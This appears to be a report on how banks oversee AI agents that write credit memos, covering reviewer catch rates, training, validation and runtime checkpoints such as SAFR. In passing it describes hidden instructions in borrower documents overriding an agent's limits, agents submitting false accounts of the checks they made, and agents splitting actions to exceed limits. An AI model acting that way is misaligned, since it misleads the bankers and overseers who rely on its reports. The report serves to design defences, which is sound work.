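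Review by exception may help reviewers stay attentive as well as save money. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 memos contain material errors, and that a rule selects 150 memos for review, including 30 of the 50 with errors. One in five of the memos the reviewers see is now wrong, instead of one in 20, which gives them a reason to stay alert. If they catch 80% of these errors, they stop 24. Reviewing all 1,000 memos would stop 30 errors at a catch rate of 60%, but only 20 if the extra volume tired the reviewers and the rate fell to 40%. In this example, review by exception stops more errors than full review whenever full review catches less than 48%.

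It also fits what happened in Wang's experiment, where a few well-aimed corrections produced the gains.

But this depends on the rule escalating the right memos, which is a strong argument for reviewing everything. The food wholesaler's memo would not trigger the rule, just as the manufacturer's file would not once the agent had added back the warehouse charge, and the agent would not report uncertainty about a guarantee it hadn't noticed. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list in advance all the ways an agent may fail, which means nobody can write a rule for each one. Someone who reads every memo may also notice a pattern, such as the agent never mentioning guarantees, that a reviewer who sees only a few escalated cases would miss.

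Whether review is worth the money depends largely on the size of the loan. If each review takes five hours at $100 an hour, reviewing 1,000 memos costs $500,000. If reviewers stop 30 errors, that is about $17,000 per error. If they stop only the three hard ones left by the better agent, it is about $167,000 per error. That is a reasonable price when the error could lead to a bad $20 million loan, but far too much when the whole loan is $300,000, especially since many loans with a flawed memo will be repaid anyway.

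For large corporate loans, a bank should have a person review every memo, because the loans are few and one prevented loss could pay for years of review. For small, numerous loans, review by exception makes more sense, but the bank should also review a random sample of the cases its rule passes, so that it can learn what the rule misses.

A reviewer can read every memo without giving every page equal attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that software check whatever needs no judgement. The reviewer can then spend her five hours on the adjustments to earnings and the parts of the accounts the memo doesn't cite.

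### Measuring whether review works

A bank can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call "canaries". Someone outside the lending team alters a few drafts, the reviewers check them as usual, and the bank counts how many of the alterations they find. The bank must record every change and correct it before anyone decides on the loan. Using old files avoids the risk that a planted error affects a real loan decision, but reviewers may then realise it is a test.

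Changed digits are easy to plant, but reviewers who catch all of them may still overlook a missing guarantee. A useful test would also delete a paragraph about a lawsuit, or add a recurring cost back to earnings with a plausible explanation. The test must include enough errors, too. If reviewers find 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could be between about 45% and 75%. That is precise enough to tell a working review from a sham one, but not to rank individual bankers who each saw only three errors.

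Blind second assessments cost more than planting errors in drafts, but they reveal more. A second banker gets the borrower's documents without the agent's draft and reaches her own conclusion, which the bank compares with the memo that the first reviewer approved. This can uncover omissions nobody thought to plant and show whether reviewers lean towards the draft's conclusion. But experienced bankers disagree about loans even without AI, so the bank should first have pairs of them assess some files blind to see how much disagreement is normal.

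If two people check the same AI drafts separately, the bank can estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and six of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, which suggests that she finds about half of all errors. Since she found 10, there are probably about 20 in total. Together they found 16, so they missed about four. This estimate is probably too low, because an error that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the other.

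For everyday use, a reviewer can also do a simpler version of the blind assessment by writing down her own view before she opens the draft. Her notes might include only the earnings figure she would use, the main risks and whether she would lend. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to prevent anchoring, and it leaves a record the bank can study later. It works only if she looks at the accounts first, which takes up some of the time the agent saved.

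The override rate alone is very little evidence of whether reviewers catch errors. Banks will be most tempted to track it because their systems can record overrides automatically. If reviewers correct 3% of memos, they could be catching every error of an agent that is wrong 3% of the time, or fewer than a third of the errors of one that is wrong 10% of the time. A falling rate could mean that the agent has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking carefully.

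High override rates are ambiguous as well. *From Text to Trust* distinguishes two kinds of mistake that an override rate doesn't separate. Overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept, and underreliance is the share of its right answers that they reject. To calculate either, a bank has to know which answers were wrong, so it still needs the planted errors or blind assessments.

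Override data is more useful alongside other records. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, whether reviewers spend longer on more complicated work, and whether they still ask for more evidence when the stakes rise. A credit risk manager who approves a two-page renewal and a $50 million acquisition loan in 15 minutes each is probably not reviewing the acquisition loan properly. The bank can also check whether the overrides were right. In consumer lending, it may learn within a year or two whether applicants approved against the system's recommendation have repaid, but in corporate lending it will usually have to ask another expert to assess the decision.

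Pan notes that a checkpoint where people rarely intervene may still be worth keeping for audit or accountability, provided the bank can explain which risk it controls. That is reasonable, but such a checkpoint shouldn't count as evidence that someone is catching errors unless the bank has tested it.

The drawback of measurement is that it means monitoring staff. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the data to judge performance, and that people adapt to whatever their managers measure. For example, reviewers rewarded for overrides can reword a paragraph in every memo, and those rewarded for long reviews can leave the memo open while doing other things.

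## How do banks train staff to supervise AI agents?

Together, DBS and Lloyds, one of Britain's largest banks, have put more than 100,000 employees through AI courses. Most of this training seems to cover what AI is and how to use it responsibly. Neither bank appears to have described a course that teaches credit risk managers to find mistakes in memos written by AI agents.

"AI training" can mean three different things. General AI literacy covers what a language model is, why it sometimes invents facts and which client data staff may give it. Training in building or using agents covers how to write instructions and connect an agent to the right data. Training in judging an agent's work has to be specific to a profession. For a credit officer, it means reading a memo alongside the borrower's accounts and working out what is wrong with the memo. A banker could understand language models well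 and build an agent to collect news about her clients without knowing whether a haulage company's truck sales will recur.

### What the big programmes teach

Singapore's three large local banks, DBS, OCBC and UOB, have committed to raising the AI literacy of all 35,000 of their employees in the country within one to two years. They had trained more than half by October 2025, according to a speech by Chee Hong Tat, deputy chairman of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (*Institute of Banking and Finance Distinction Evening*, 2025). The Institute of Banking and Finance (IBF), a not-for-profit body, accredits the courses. IBF's *Jobs Transformation Map* lists three foundational skills: the principles and applications of AI, its ethical use, and prompt design (writing good instructions for a model). IBF also wants staff to get separate training on the tools they use in their own jobs. Learning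 to review a credit memo would belong in that training.

Public money pays for part of the wider effort. IBF offers banks up to 90% salary support in some cases to reskill mid-career staff or new hires, according to The Straits Times' *Inside Singapore's AI bootcamp to retrain 35,000 bankers*. In *Speech by Minister for Trade and Industry* (2026), Tan See Leng describes a further grant for redesigning jobs. The Straits Times reports that the unspoken aim is to limit the kind of job losses seen at some American and European firms. That aim is reasonable, but a programme can keep people employed without making them better at catching errors.

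By August 2026, DBS had taught basic AI skills to all 40,000 of its employees. It had also trained more than 11,000 people whose roles AI had significantly changed, according to Human Resources Online's *DBS & IBF sign MOU to build AI skills across the bank* (2026). These may include some of the bankers who now receive AI-written memos, but DBS gave no breakdown by role.

DBS also teaches people to build agents. At a meeting of 200 to 300 senior leaders, everyone learned to make one, and staff created 10,000 personal agents within a few months of getting the tools in late 2025, The Business Times reports. Building an agent probably teaches some caution, because the builder sees it misread her instructions. But the chief executive's agent collects news about banks, and a mistake in that task would do little harm. The bank also asks its veterans to "download your brain" into a shared knowledge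 base so that younger staff can learn from past mistakes. Those records could be very useful for teaching review if trainers turn them into cases.

In January 2026 Lloyds set out to make all 67,000 employees AI literate by the end of the year, starting with a module on responsible, safe and ethical use, according to Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Bank to train all staff on artificial intelligence*. Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Bank staff have taken 400,000 AI courses since January* reports that about 65,000 people had taken courses by June, or roughly six each. More than 200 senior staff had earlier taken an 80-hour programme on finding uses for AI and leading its introduction. The bank is also filling 300 agentic AI roles, including engineers, data scientists and responsible AI specialists, and starting 33 apprentices in AI engineering. These specialists will build and govern agents rather than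 review loans.

The job titles closest to AI supervision are in DBS's call centres, where the bank has retrained customer service officers for roles such as "AI Agent Monitoring Manager" and "Gen AI Evaluator", according to Indiplomacy's *Deputy PM urges financial firms to upskill, not just slash headcount* (2026).

### Little is public about training for credit officers

Banks may well train credit officers internally without announcing it. DBS presumably taught the 150 people in its pilot something about checking drafts, and it already had a learning roadmap for credit assessment in 2024, according to IBF (2024). But a bank looking for good practice to copy would find little published.

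One of the few public courses on the subject is Financial Ed Inc's *Using AI in Credit Analysis* (2026), a 90-minute webinar for American lenders. It comes with a checklist that rightly covers source support, calculations, assumptions, omissions and contradictory information in AI output. But the webinar also covers prompts, data privacy, fair lending, fraud and three types of commercial loan, which leaves little time for practice. *Credit Risk Management* (2026), a $2,000 online course from Risk.net, covers AI in credit risk frameworks and is meant for model validators, auditors and data scientists as well as credit staff.

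Ordinary credit training may be more useful to a reviewer than either. RMA, an American association of risk managers, runs a *Commercial Lending School* that covers six core subjects, including cash flow analysis and writing the credit analysis, along with four case studies.

### What a reviewer has to be able to do

Reviewers have to trace figures to their sources, including checking that a number on the cited page is for the right company and year. To notice what is missing, they need their own idea of what a memo about that kind of borrower should contain. When they override the agent, they have to give a reason that another banker can check. They also have to recognise which questions they can't settle and should escalate.

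Staff who supervise an agent also need to know where it tends to fail. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures of whether a pattern of failure is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones among the cases that fit it.

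Suppose an agent makes a material error in 50 of 1,000 memos. In 60 memos it adds a supposedly one-off cost back to earnings, and 20 of those memos are wrong. The rule "Check one-off costs" then covers 40% of the errors (20/50). Its error ratio is 0.5 (20 wrong memos to 40 sound ones), which just meets the threshold that Stringham and colleagues used. Suppose also that 600 of the memos concern complicated borrowers and 45 of these are wrong. "Be careful with complicated borrowers" covers 90% of the errors, but its error ratio is only 0.08 (45/555), so a reviewer who followed it would spend most of the time on sound memos.

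These lessons can go out of date when the bank changes its model. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five error patterns worth teaching, which covered 38% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which covered 11%. Both models are old, but the comparison suggests that a better model's remaining errors may be harder to teach people about.

In an experiment by Stringham and colleagues, people who had learned a model's failure patterns got better at predicting when it would fail, but the combined accuracy of the people and the model did not improve. One possible reason is that a person can know a model is wrong without being able to work out the right answer. For example, a credit officer who knows that her agent misjudges one-off costs still has to assess those costs herself.

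### An exercise with a flawed memo

A bank could practise all of these skills with an exercise like the following. A packaging company wants $12 million for new machines. The trainee gets two hours, the company's documents and an agent's memo, which recommends approval. According to the memo, debt after the loan will be $15 million, or 3.0 times earnings of $5 million, and the policy ceiling is 3.5. The trainer has put in four faults:

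- The memo says that orders cover 14 months of sales and cites page 31. Page 31 gives four months.
- Earnings include an $800,000 insurance payout after a fire. Without it they are $4.2 million, and debt is 3.6 times earnings, which is over the ceiling. The figure matches the accounts, so tracing it won't reveal the problem.
- The lease on the company's only factory ends in 18 months, and the memo doesn't mention it.
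- The memo says that the company's existing lender allows new borrowing, but the loan agreement in the file has pages missing. The trainee can't settle this, so she should ask for the pages and hold the memo.

The file should also contain something that looks wrong but is correct. For example, the company's customers might owe it twice as much as a year earlier only because the largest one paid two days after the year ended. Some memos in the series should have no faults. Otherwise trainees will learn to object to everything, and the loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment already relied too little on good AI advice.

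The trainer would count the faults each trainee found and the sound passages they wrongly changed, and should also assess the reasons they recorded. "Earnings adjusted" is too vague, while "excluded fire insurance payout, debt now 3.6 times earnings, refer as policy exception" lets the next person check the decision. The trainee should then see how an experienced credit risk manager assessed the same file.

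A bank can test whether a course worked by having trainees review one memo before it and a comparable one after it, ideally comparing their results with those of colleagues who haven't taken it yet. Counting courses can't show this, because a Lloyds employee could finish her six without ever looking for an error in a loan file.

### Does training reduce automation bias?

Training seems to reduce automation bias somewhat, but much of it remains. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the most relevant trial, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All of them had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group's accuracy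 was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, accuracy on those was about 28 points lower.

The trial had no untrained doctors, so it doesn't show whether the course helped. They might have done even worse without it.

Other studies are more encouraging. *Check the box!* describes an older flight-simulator experiment in which participants who were taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than the control group. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who had attended a workshop on AI judged its answers more accurately than other students. After accepting a vague prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others.

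*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US military academy followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the general public in 9.0%. Training could explain part of the gap, but cadets also differ from the public in many other ways. They seemed no more willing than the public to accept correct advice. The experiment tested only whether people followed wrong information, so it provides no evidence about whether staff would notice a missing guarantee.

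Professional experience also helps people catch an AI system's errors, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

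Better screen design can add to the benefits of training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training reviewed cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were deliberately wrong. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others. A bank could put similar lights beside each adjustment to earnings, but they would not flag a lease the agent left out, because there would be no sentence to put a light beside.

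### Courses after hours and more clients

Staff have to fit the training around their existing work. A branch manager who has worked at a Singapore bank for more than 40 years told The Straits Times that staff take online AI courses after work because the day is too busy, and then try to pass a test. Tired staff can still pass a multiple-choice test on AI ethics, but they will probably learn less from two hours of working through a difficult loan file.

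Bankers may not spend the time that AI saves on careful review, either. One private banker told the newspaper that preparing an order form now takes him 10 to 12 minutes instead of about an hour, and that his bosses expect more of him as a result. Mohan Jayaraman of the consultancy Bain said banks could give each relationship manager 60 or 70 clients instead of 50. McKinsey's *Agentic AI is here. Is your bank's frontline team ready?* also predicts that bankers will cover about 40% more clients, and argues that they will do so by working smarter rather than by being stretched thinner.

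Whether agents give staff more time to check credit work depends on how many clients the bank then assigns them. Suppose a relationship manager spends 40% of her week on memos and related work for 50 clients. The 30% saving that DBS wants would cut this to 28%. If the bank then gives her 70 similar clients, credit work rises back to 39% of her week, and she has 30% less time for it per client than before. She may still do better work in that time, since the agents have done the typing and searching, but she has no spare hours to read the accounts independently.

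### Who will review the memos in ten years?

Today's credit risk managers learned their job mostly by writing memos that senior colleagues sharply criticized. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, makes the general point in the title of *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* (2026). If agents write the first drafts, a new analyst may check hundreds of memos without ever having written one from a borrower's accounts.

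A theory by the economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo, described in Kellogg Insight (2026), explains why employers might let this happen. Apprentices do menial work in exchange for training. A senior banker will spend an hour correcting an analyst who saves her a day of entering accounts into a template, but she has less reason to do so once an agent enters them almost for free. In the theory, AI also makes advanced trainees more productive and gives them more to learn, but getting people to that stage is difficult.

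McKinsey reports that a third of employers in a March 2026 survey of about 1,500 executives and talent leaders said AI had already reduced the basic tasks from which juniors learn. Yet nearly three times as many respondents expected AI to increase entry-level hiring that year as expected a decrease. DBS plans to take on 500 young people in Singapore in 2026 through its trainee, internship and management programmes. This maintains the supply of junior staff, but they will still need opportunities to learn credit work.

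The best evidence of skill loss in office work comes from an accounting firm. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) found that reliance on automation made both staff and the organisation complacent, and that neither workers nor managers necessarily noticed the loss. When the firm stopped using its software for fixed-asset accounting, its accountants could no longer do the task, according to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*. A bank with a similar problem might discover it only when its agents failed, or when it needed someone to explain why a memo was wrong.

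Short experiments also suggest that people who are still learning a skill may learn less when AI helps them. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a trial in which 52 software developers learned a new programming library. Those with AI help scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. In experiments with 1,222 people, participants who lost their AI assistant after about ten minutes solved fewer problems than people who had never had one, especially if they had asked it for answers rather than hints.

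It is much less clear that experts lose skills they already have. The best-known study found that experienced doctors detected growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, but in only 22.4% of those they later did without it. This finding is contested because the two groups of patients differed, only 19 doctors took part, and other measures of detection didn't fall significantly (*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026). Banks probably face a larger risk from new analysts never learning to write a memo than from experienced analysts forgetting how.

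The most promising remedy is to have juniors do some of the work by hand first. IBTimes UK's *The Office Apprenticeship That Built Generations of Experts Is Disappearing* describes a property firm where junior staff walk the neighbourhoods and prepare market assessments themselves, then compare their work with an AI version. A bank could do the same with old loan files, where the trainer already knows whether the borrower repaid. Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* proposes supervised posts like those of junior doctors. In a bank, these could include a rotation through the team that deals with failing loans, where a trainee would see what earlier memos had missed. Bank of America is building AI simulations to speed up learning on the job.

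How juniors use the agent also matters. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that giving people feedback on their own use of AI led them to let it answer for them less often. This may protect learning, but getting AI users to outperform people who never had AI is still an unsolved problem, according to the paper. A chat window that asks analysts for their own view before answering is therefore worth trying, but it shouldn't replace practice without the agent.

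Practice takes a lot of time. If a memo takes 40 hours and each junior writes six a year unaided, that is 240 hours, or about 13% of an 1,800-hour working year. If DBS meets its target, a relationship manager will save at most 12% of her time. Proper practice could therefore use up the whole saving for juniors, but only in their first few years and only for a small part of the workforce. A large bank can spare the hours. Smaller banks may not be able to, since RMA says that many banks are short of analysts and few can commit the resources needed even for a traditional credit training programme.

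## What controls can a bank place on an agent before and while it acts?

Training takes years to show results, and even good reviewers miss things, so a bank also needs controls that work without a person watching. Before launch, it can decide which data and tools an agent gets and test how well the agent performs. Once the agent is running, software can check each action before it takes effect. These controls are much better at keeping an agent within its permissions than at making its credit judgements sound.

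### Before the agent touches a live loan

A bank should start by listing every agent in an inventory. The entry for an agent that renews small business loans would name an owner who is responsible for it and record the agent's purpose, language model and version, the data it can read, the actions it can take and its credit limit. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes a similar document for each agent a company deploys. Without a named owner, an agent can easily keep running after the employee who built it has left.

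DBS keeps such a registry. Tan Su Shan, the bank's chief executive, told The Business Times that the bank can see all its agents there, with numbers and identification details, and that it can trace and evaluate them. Her account doesn't cover how the evaluations work or what happens to an agent that does badly.

The next step is to limit which data and tools the agent can use. A written instruction such as "never change the loan record" is a weak limit, because a language model may misread it, and hidden text in a borrower's document may override it. If the agent's login can only read the record, the limit holds whatever the model produces. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) proposes tight limits in which the agent gets one tool that can only read and one that can only submit proposals, and each run is limited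 to five minutes, 16 tool calls and $5. The paper's test software doesn't yet enforce these limits.

Banks in Singapore can use the MindForge toolkit as a detailed guide to this preparation. Twenty-four financial firms and other partners wrote it with MAS, the country's financial regulator. It contains a 26-page handbook for executives, a 173-page handbook for the staff who do the work, and 23 pages of case studies (Yeo, 2026, *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions*). According to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*, the executive handbook has 17 "considerations", including an inventory, testing before launch, contingency plans and a record of changes, and recommends stricter controls for riskier uses.

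The case studies come from DBS, the Swiss bank Julius Baer, the insurer Prudential and an unnamed investment firm. DBS says it assesses each use of AI for materiality and tracks all its models in a central repository. It introduced CodeBuddy, an assistant for programmers, in phases, with human oversight and strict data controls. A phased launch would also suit a lending agent.

Testing should start with the bank's own past credit files and cover more than the finished memo. LatticeFlow AI, which sells AI evaluation software, has published a list of controls based on IMDA's agentic AI framework. The company recommends testing the whole workflow, including the agent's tool calls and intermediate steps, and having the agent attempt forbidden actions to confirm that the restrictions work.

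An agent that makes no serious errors on a few files may still have a high error rate. According to Ahmadi Achachlouei, if an agent makes no serious error in *n* independent cases, the bank can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 22% for 12 cases. The bank would need 299 cases without a serious error to lower that limit to 1%, and several versions of the same file don't count as independent cases.

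The bank can then run a trial in which the agent and the bankers assess the same applications separately and only the bankers' decisions count. If they disagree on 24 of 300 renewals, for example, another banker could assess those 24 without knowing which answers came from the agent. That banker should also assess some of the other 276, since the agent and the bankers may have made the same mistake. The trial creates extra work for no immediate saving, but it is the only one of these tests that uses current borrowers and documents.

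### Why an agent is harder to validate than a credit score

In independent validation, people who didn't build a system test whether it is fit for its purpose. They can test a credit scoring model by comparing its predictions with actual defaults. If the model gives each of 5,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default and 180 of them default instead of about 100, it is probably too optimistic. Validators have no clear standard for a credit memo, because two good memos on the same company can differ in length, emphasis and even recommendation. They need experienced bankers to grade the memos, which is slow, and the bankers may disagree.

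An agent can also reach its answer by far more routes. If it chooses among five tools at each of 10 steps, it has nearly 10 million possible sequences (5^10), and validators can examine only a tiny share of them. Many will be equivalent or absurd, but validators can't know in advance which of the others the agent will take with an unusual borrower.

A third difficulty is that the agent may change after validation. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that traditional model risk management, a bank's process for testing, approving and monitoring its models, assumes that a model stays the same until somebody records a change. But someone can shift an agent's purpose by editing its instructions outside that process. If a sales manager adds the line "emphasise the client's strengths", for example, the memos become more favourable even though the language model, the software and the inventory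 entry stay the same. The agent's inputs also include search results and the output of other agents, which nobody can fix in advance.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) is more optimistic about the existing process, arguing that the usual cycle of inventory, development standards, validation and monitoring carries over well to agents. The two papers' views are compatible if banks keep these steps but change what triggers them. Han proposes that a bank reauthorise an agent whenever its language model, the arrangement of its components or an outside connection changes, instead of waiting for a scheduled review.

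That could mean frequent reviews, since the four releases of Claude Opus that Han compared came about two months apart. A practical compromise would be to rerun a fixed set of past files automatically after every change, and to repeat the full validation only if the results differ or the change is large.

Han also wants banks to keep enough evidence to reproduce what an agent did, including a copy of the model, the exact data each tool received, the randomness settings and the policy limits in force. A bank that rents its model from a supplier usually can't keep a copy. In that case, Han advises delegating less to the agent or running a model on the bank's own computers. Running its own model lets the bank control updates, but it may have to accept a weaker model and will need staff to run it.

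An outside auditor can certify a bank under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that this certifies the bank's management system, not the behavior of any particular agent.

### How much of the gain comes from the agent?

Suppose a bank digitises its loan files, installs software that calculates the ratios and introduces an agent in the same month. A memo that took 40 hours now takes 28, and the bank credits the agent with saving 12 hours. If the digital files and the ratio software would have cut the time to 31 hours on their own, the agent saved only three.

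Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes a way to distinguish the gains from an agent from those of ordinary automation. The paper concerns agents that help bank staff validate credit scoring models, but the method would work for memos too. The method first measures the gain from ordinary automation by comparing the existing human process with a workflow that uses digital records and fixed automatic tests but no language model. It then adds one agent task to that workflow and credits the agent only with faults the automatic tests didn't already report.

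Nobody knows yet how the gain divides, because Ahmadi Achachlouei hasn't run a language model through the test. Ahmadi Achachlouei instead checks whether the scoring method can tell good work from bad, using six versions of an invented credit scorecard containing five planted faults. The automatic tests report three of the five. One of the two they don't report is a developer's claim that the model is well calibrated, when one group of borrowers had 45 defaults against an expected 20.

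Five simple scripts then stood in for the agent. One gave the ideal answers. Of the other four, one repeated the automatic test results, one asked for more evidence every time, one flagged harmless differences as faults, and one accepted the developer's claims. On an ordinary count, each of these four flawed scripts found three of the five faults, but the automatic tests had already found all three. Only the ideal script found the other two.

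The ordinary count can rise even when the agent has not improved. When Ahmadi Achachlouei turned the calibration check into another automatic test, the count for the script that only repeated test results rose from three faults to four. A bank that kept upgrading its software could see its agent's score rise every year and wrongly conclude that the agent was learning.

The paper also estimates how much time an agent must save to pay for itself, after subtracting the time staff spend checking its work. The minimum saving in hours per job is *h* = (*C*/*N* + *c*)/*r*, where *C* is the fixed cost, *N* the number of jobs, *c* the extra cost per job and *r* the hourly cost of staff. With a fixed cost of $100,000, an extra cost of $100 per job and staff at $150 an hour, the agent must save 67 hours per job if there are 10 jobs, but only 14 if there are 50. The threshold is also 14 hours for a memo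 system that costs $10 million and produces 5,000 memos, because the bank spreads the higher fixed cost over more jobs.

Validators should also question their own tests. Earlier versions of Ahmadi Achachlouei's test software passed all their own checks despite containing nine defects in total. In one version, the wording of the files contained hints about the answers, and another version did not penalize the agent for false alarms. The planned next step is a pilot with a real language model on 12 independent sets of cases, which could show whether the method is practical but would be too small to establish that serious errors are rare.

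### A checkpoint before each action

Banks validate an agent before launch and audit it afterwards, often weeks later. An agent that can approve loans could do a lot of damage in between. To address that gap, a bank can use a runtime checkpoint, which automatically checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out.

The most detailed proposal for lenders and other financial firms is *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), which MAS published on 3 July 2026. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists the eight firms that developed it with MAS: Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. SAFR is an industry proposal, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that it is not regulatory guidance and does not indicate what future guidance will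 be.

Under SAFR, each action an agent proposes comes with a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components that use the envelope: one confirms the agent's identity, one stores the bank's rules, one determines what happens to the proposal, and one keeps the log.

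The following invented case shows how these controls could work. A printing company has a $200,000 credit line that expires on 30 June. The bank's renewal agent has delegated authority up to $100,000. It reads the company's latest accounts and proposes to renew the line for a year on the same terms.

The agent first fills in the envelope. The proposed action is a one-year renewal of $200,000. The reasons are steady sales and no missed payments, and the evidence is the accounts, the payment history and a list of the checks the agent made.

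The identity component first looks the agent up in the bank's registry. The agent is registered and has permission to propose renewals, so the proposal proceeds. If the request had come from an unregistered copy that someone in the technology department was testing, the component would have stopped it, even if the renewal was sensible.

Next, the system retrieves the controls that apply. Boksic (2026) explains in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* that SAFR has two kinds. Generic controls, such as limits on authority and exposure, give a definite answer, while AI-specific controls, such as checks on whether the evidence is good enough, often give only a probability. For the printer, the generic controls include the agent's $100,000 limit and a requirement for accounts less than a year old. An AI-specific control might check whether the accounts support the claim of steady sales.

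The bank has to write even simple rules carefully. Renewing a $200,000 credit line adds no new debt, so a badly written rule could count the amount as zero and let the agent proceed. The rule should state that a renewal counts at its full amount.

The decision component, which SAFR calls the "disposition engine", compares the proposal with the rules. Because $200,000 exceeds $100,000, the agent can't proceed alone. The bank could set the engine to deny every such request, but escalation makes more sense because the renewal is legitimate and someone at the bank has authority to approve it. SAFR's four outcomes might apply to the renewal agent as follows.

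| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny | An unregistered agent proposes the renewal |
| Escalate to a person | The agent proposes to renew $200,000 |
| Execute automatically | The agent proposes to renew $60,000 and the proposal meets every rule |
| Observe: proceed, but flag for review | The agent proposes to renew $95,000 after an unusually long search |

According to Boksic, a bank sets these outcomes based on how reversible an action is, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators and how unusual it is.

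The proposal now goes to a banker with authority for at least $200,000. SAFR criticizes current practice because an escalation is often just an email or a flag on a screen, with no deadline and no record for auditors. Here the banker gets the envelope and a deadline well before 30 June. She can approve, refuse or ask for more evidence, but the review again depends on her reading the accounts properly.

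The banker's approval has to be specific. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* reports that finance chiefs are moving approval outside the AI system and tying it to an exact amount, recipient and account. If the banker approves $200,000 for one year, the agent can't use that approval to renew at $250,000 or for three years.

Finally, the log records the envelope, the agent's authority, the rules applied, the outcome and the reason for it, and how long each stage took. Nobody can edit earlier entries without leaving a trace. If the printer fails in October, the bank can use the log to show that the agent stayed within its limits and that a named banker approved the loan.

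The log is reliable only if its sources are, though, and the agent itself writes the envelope's account of the checks it made. SAFR acknowledges that hidden instructions in a document could lead an agent to submit a false but consistent account. Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to connect an agent to SAFR: the agent produces the record itself, or a gateway intercepts its outgoing requests. The gateway is safer because it can record that the agent never opened the payment history it claims to have checked. Boksic's employer, Treblle, sells software for monitoring such requests, but the argument for an independent record is sound. An independent record works only inside the bank, however. If another firm's agent supplies a figure without recording its source, the bank's log can't show where the figure came from.

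Rajah & Tann Asia lists SAFR's applications so far as payments, wealth management and client engagement, so SAFR has not yet been publicly tested on loans.

### What a checkpoint lets through

An agent can break a rule through a series of actions that are each allowed. Suppose the printer's $200,000 is split between two credit lines of $100,000, and the agent renews one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Each renewal is within the agent's $100,000 limit, but together they are twice that. The agent may simply be treating the renewals as separate tasks, with no intent to evade the limit. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that many of the violations companies care about happen this way, and proposes rules that cover the whole sequence of actions. For lending, the obvious rule is to apply the limit to the total owed by the borrower and its related companies.

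Bad credit judgement is a harder problem. Suppose a café wants to renew a $90,000 loan with payments of $20,000 a year. The bank's policy requires earnings of at least 1.25 times the payments. The agent reports earnings of $26,000, a ratio of 1.3, but $6,000 of that was a one-off government grant. Without the grant, the ratio is 1.0, so the café's earnings would only just cover the payments.

The checkpoint confirms that the agent is registered, the amount is below $100,000, the accounts are recent and the ratio is above 1.25, so it lets the renewal through and records everything accurately. A second language model that checks the evidence might detect the grant, so SAFR's AI-specific controls could catch some errors of this kind. But that second model is also making a credit judgement, and the bank has to validate it too.

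*Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) also distinguishes limiting what a model may do from establishing that it is fit for its intended use. PYMNTS suggests that the biggest financial risk from an agent is that it does exactly what it has permission to do.

A limit on each loan also doesn't limit the total. If the agent makes 1,000 loans of $90,000, it has lent $90 million without exceeding its authority. The bank should cap the total too, for example at $2 million a month for a new agent, and raise the cap only after bankers have reassessed a random sample of the loans. The cap wouldn't prevent the café's loan, but it would limit how many similar loans the bank makes before somebody notices.

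### Monitoring and shutting down an agent

The Straits Times (2025) reports that OCBC has a central system that monitors all its generative and agentic models for accuracy, consistency and invented facts. Such a system can catch a figure that doesn't match its source. To catch changes in judgement, a bank needs to compare results over time. If the renewal agent escalated 20% of proposals in March and 5% in April, and the borrowers hadn't changed, the agent's owner should find out why. The cause might be an updated language model, an edited instruction or a new way of adjusting earnings.

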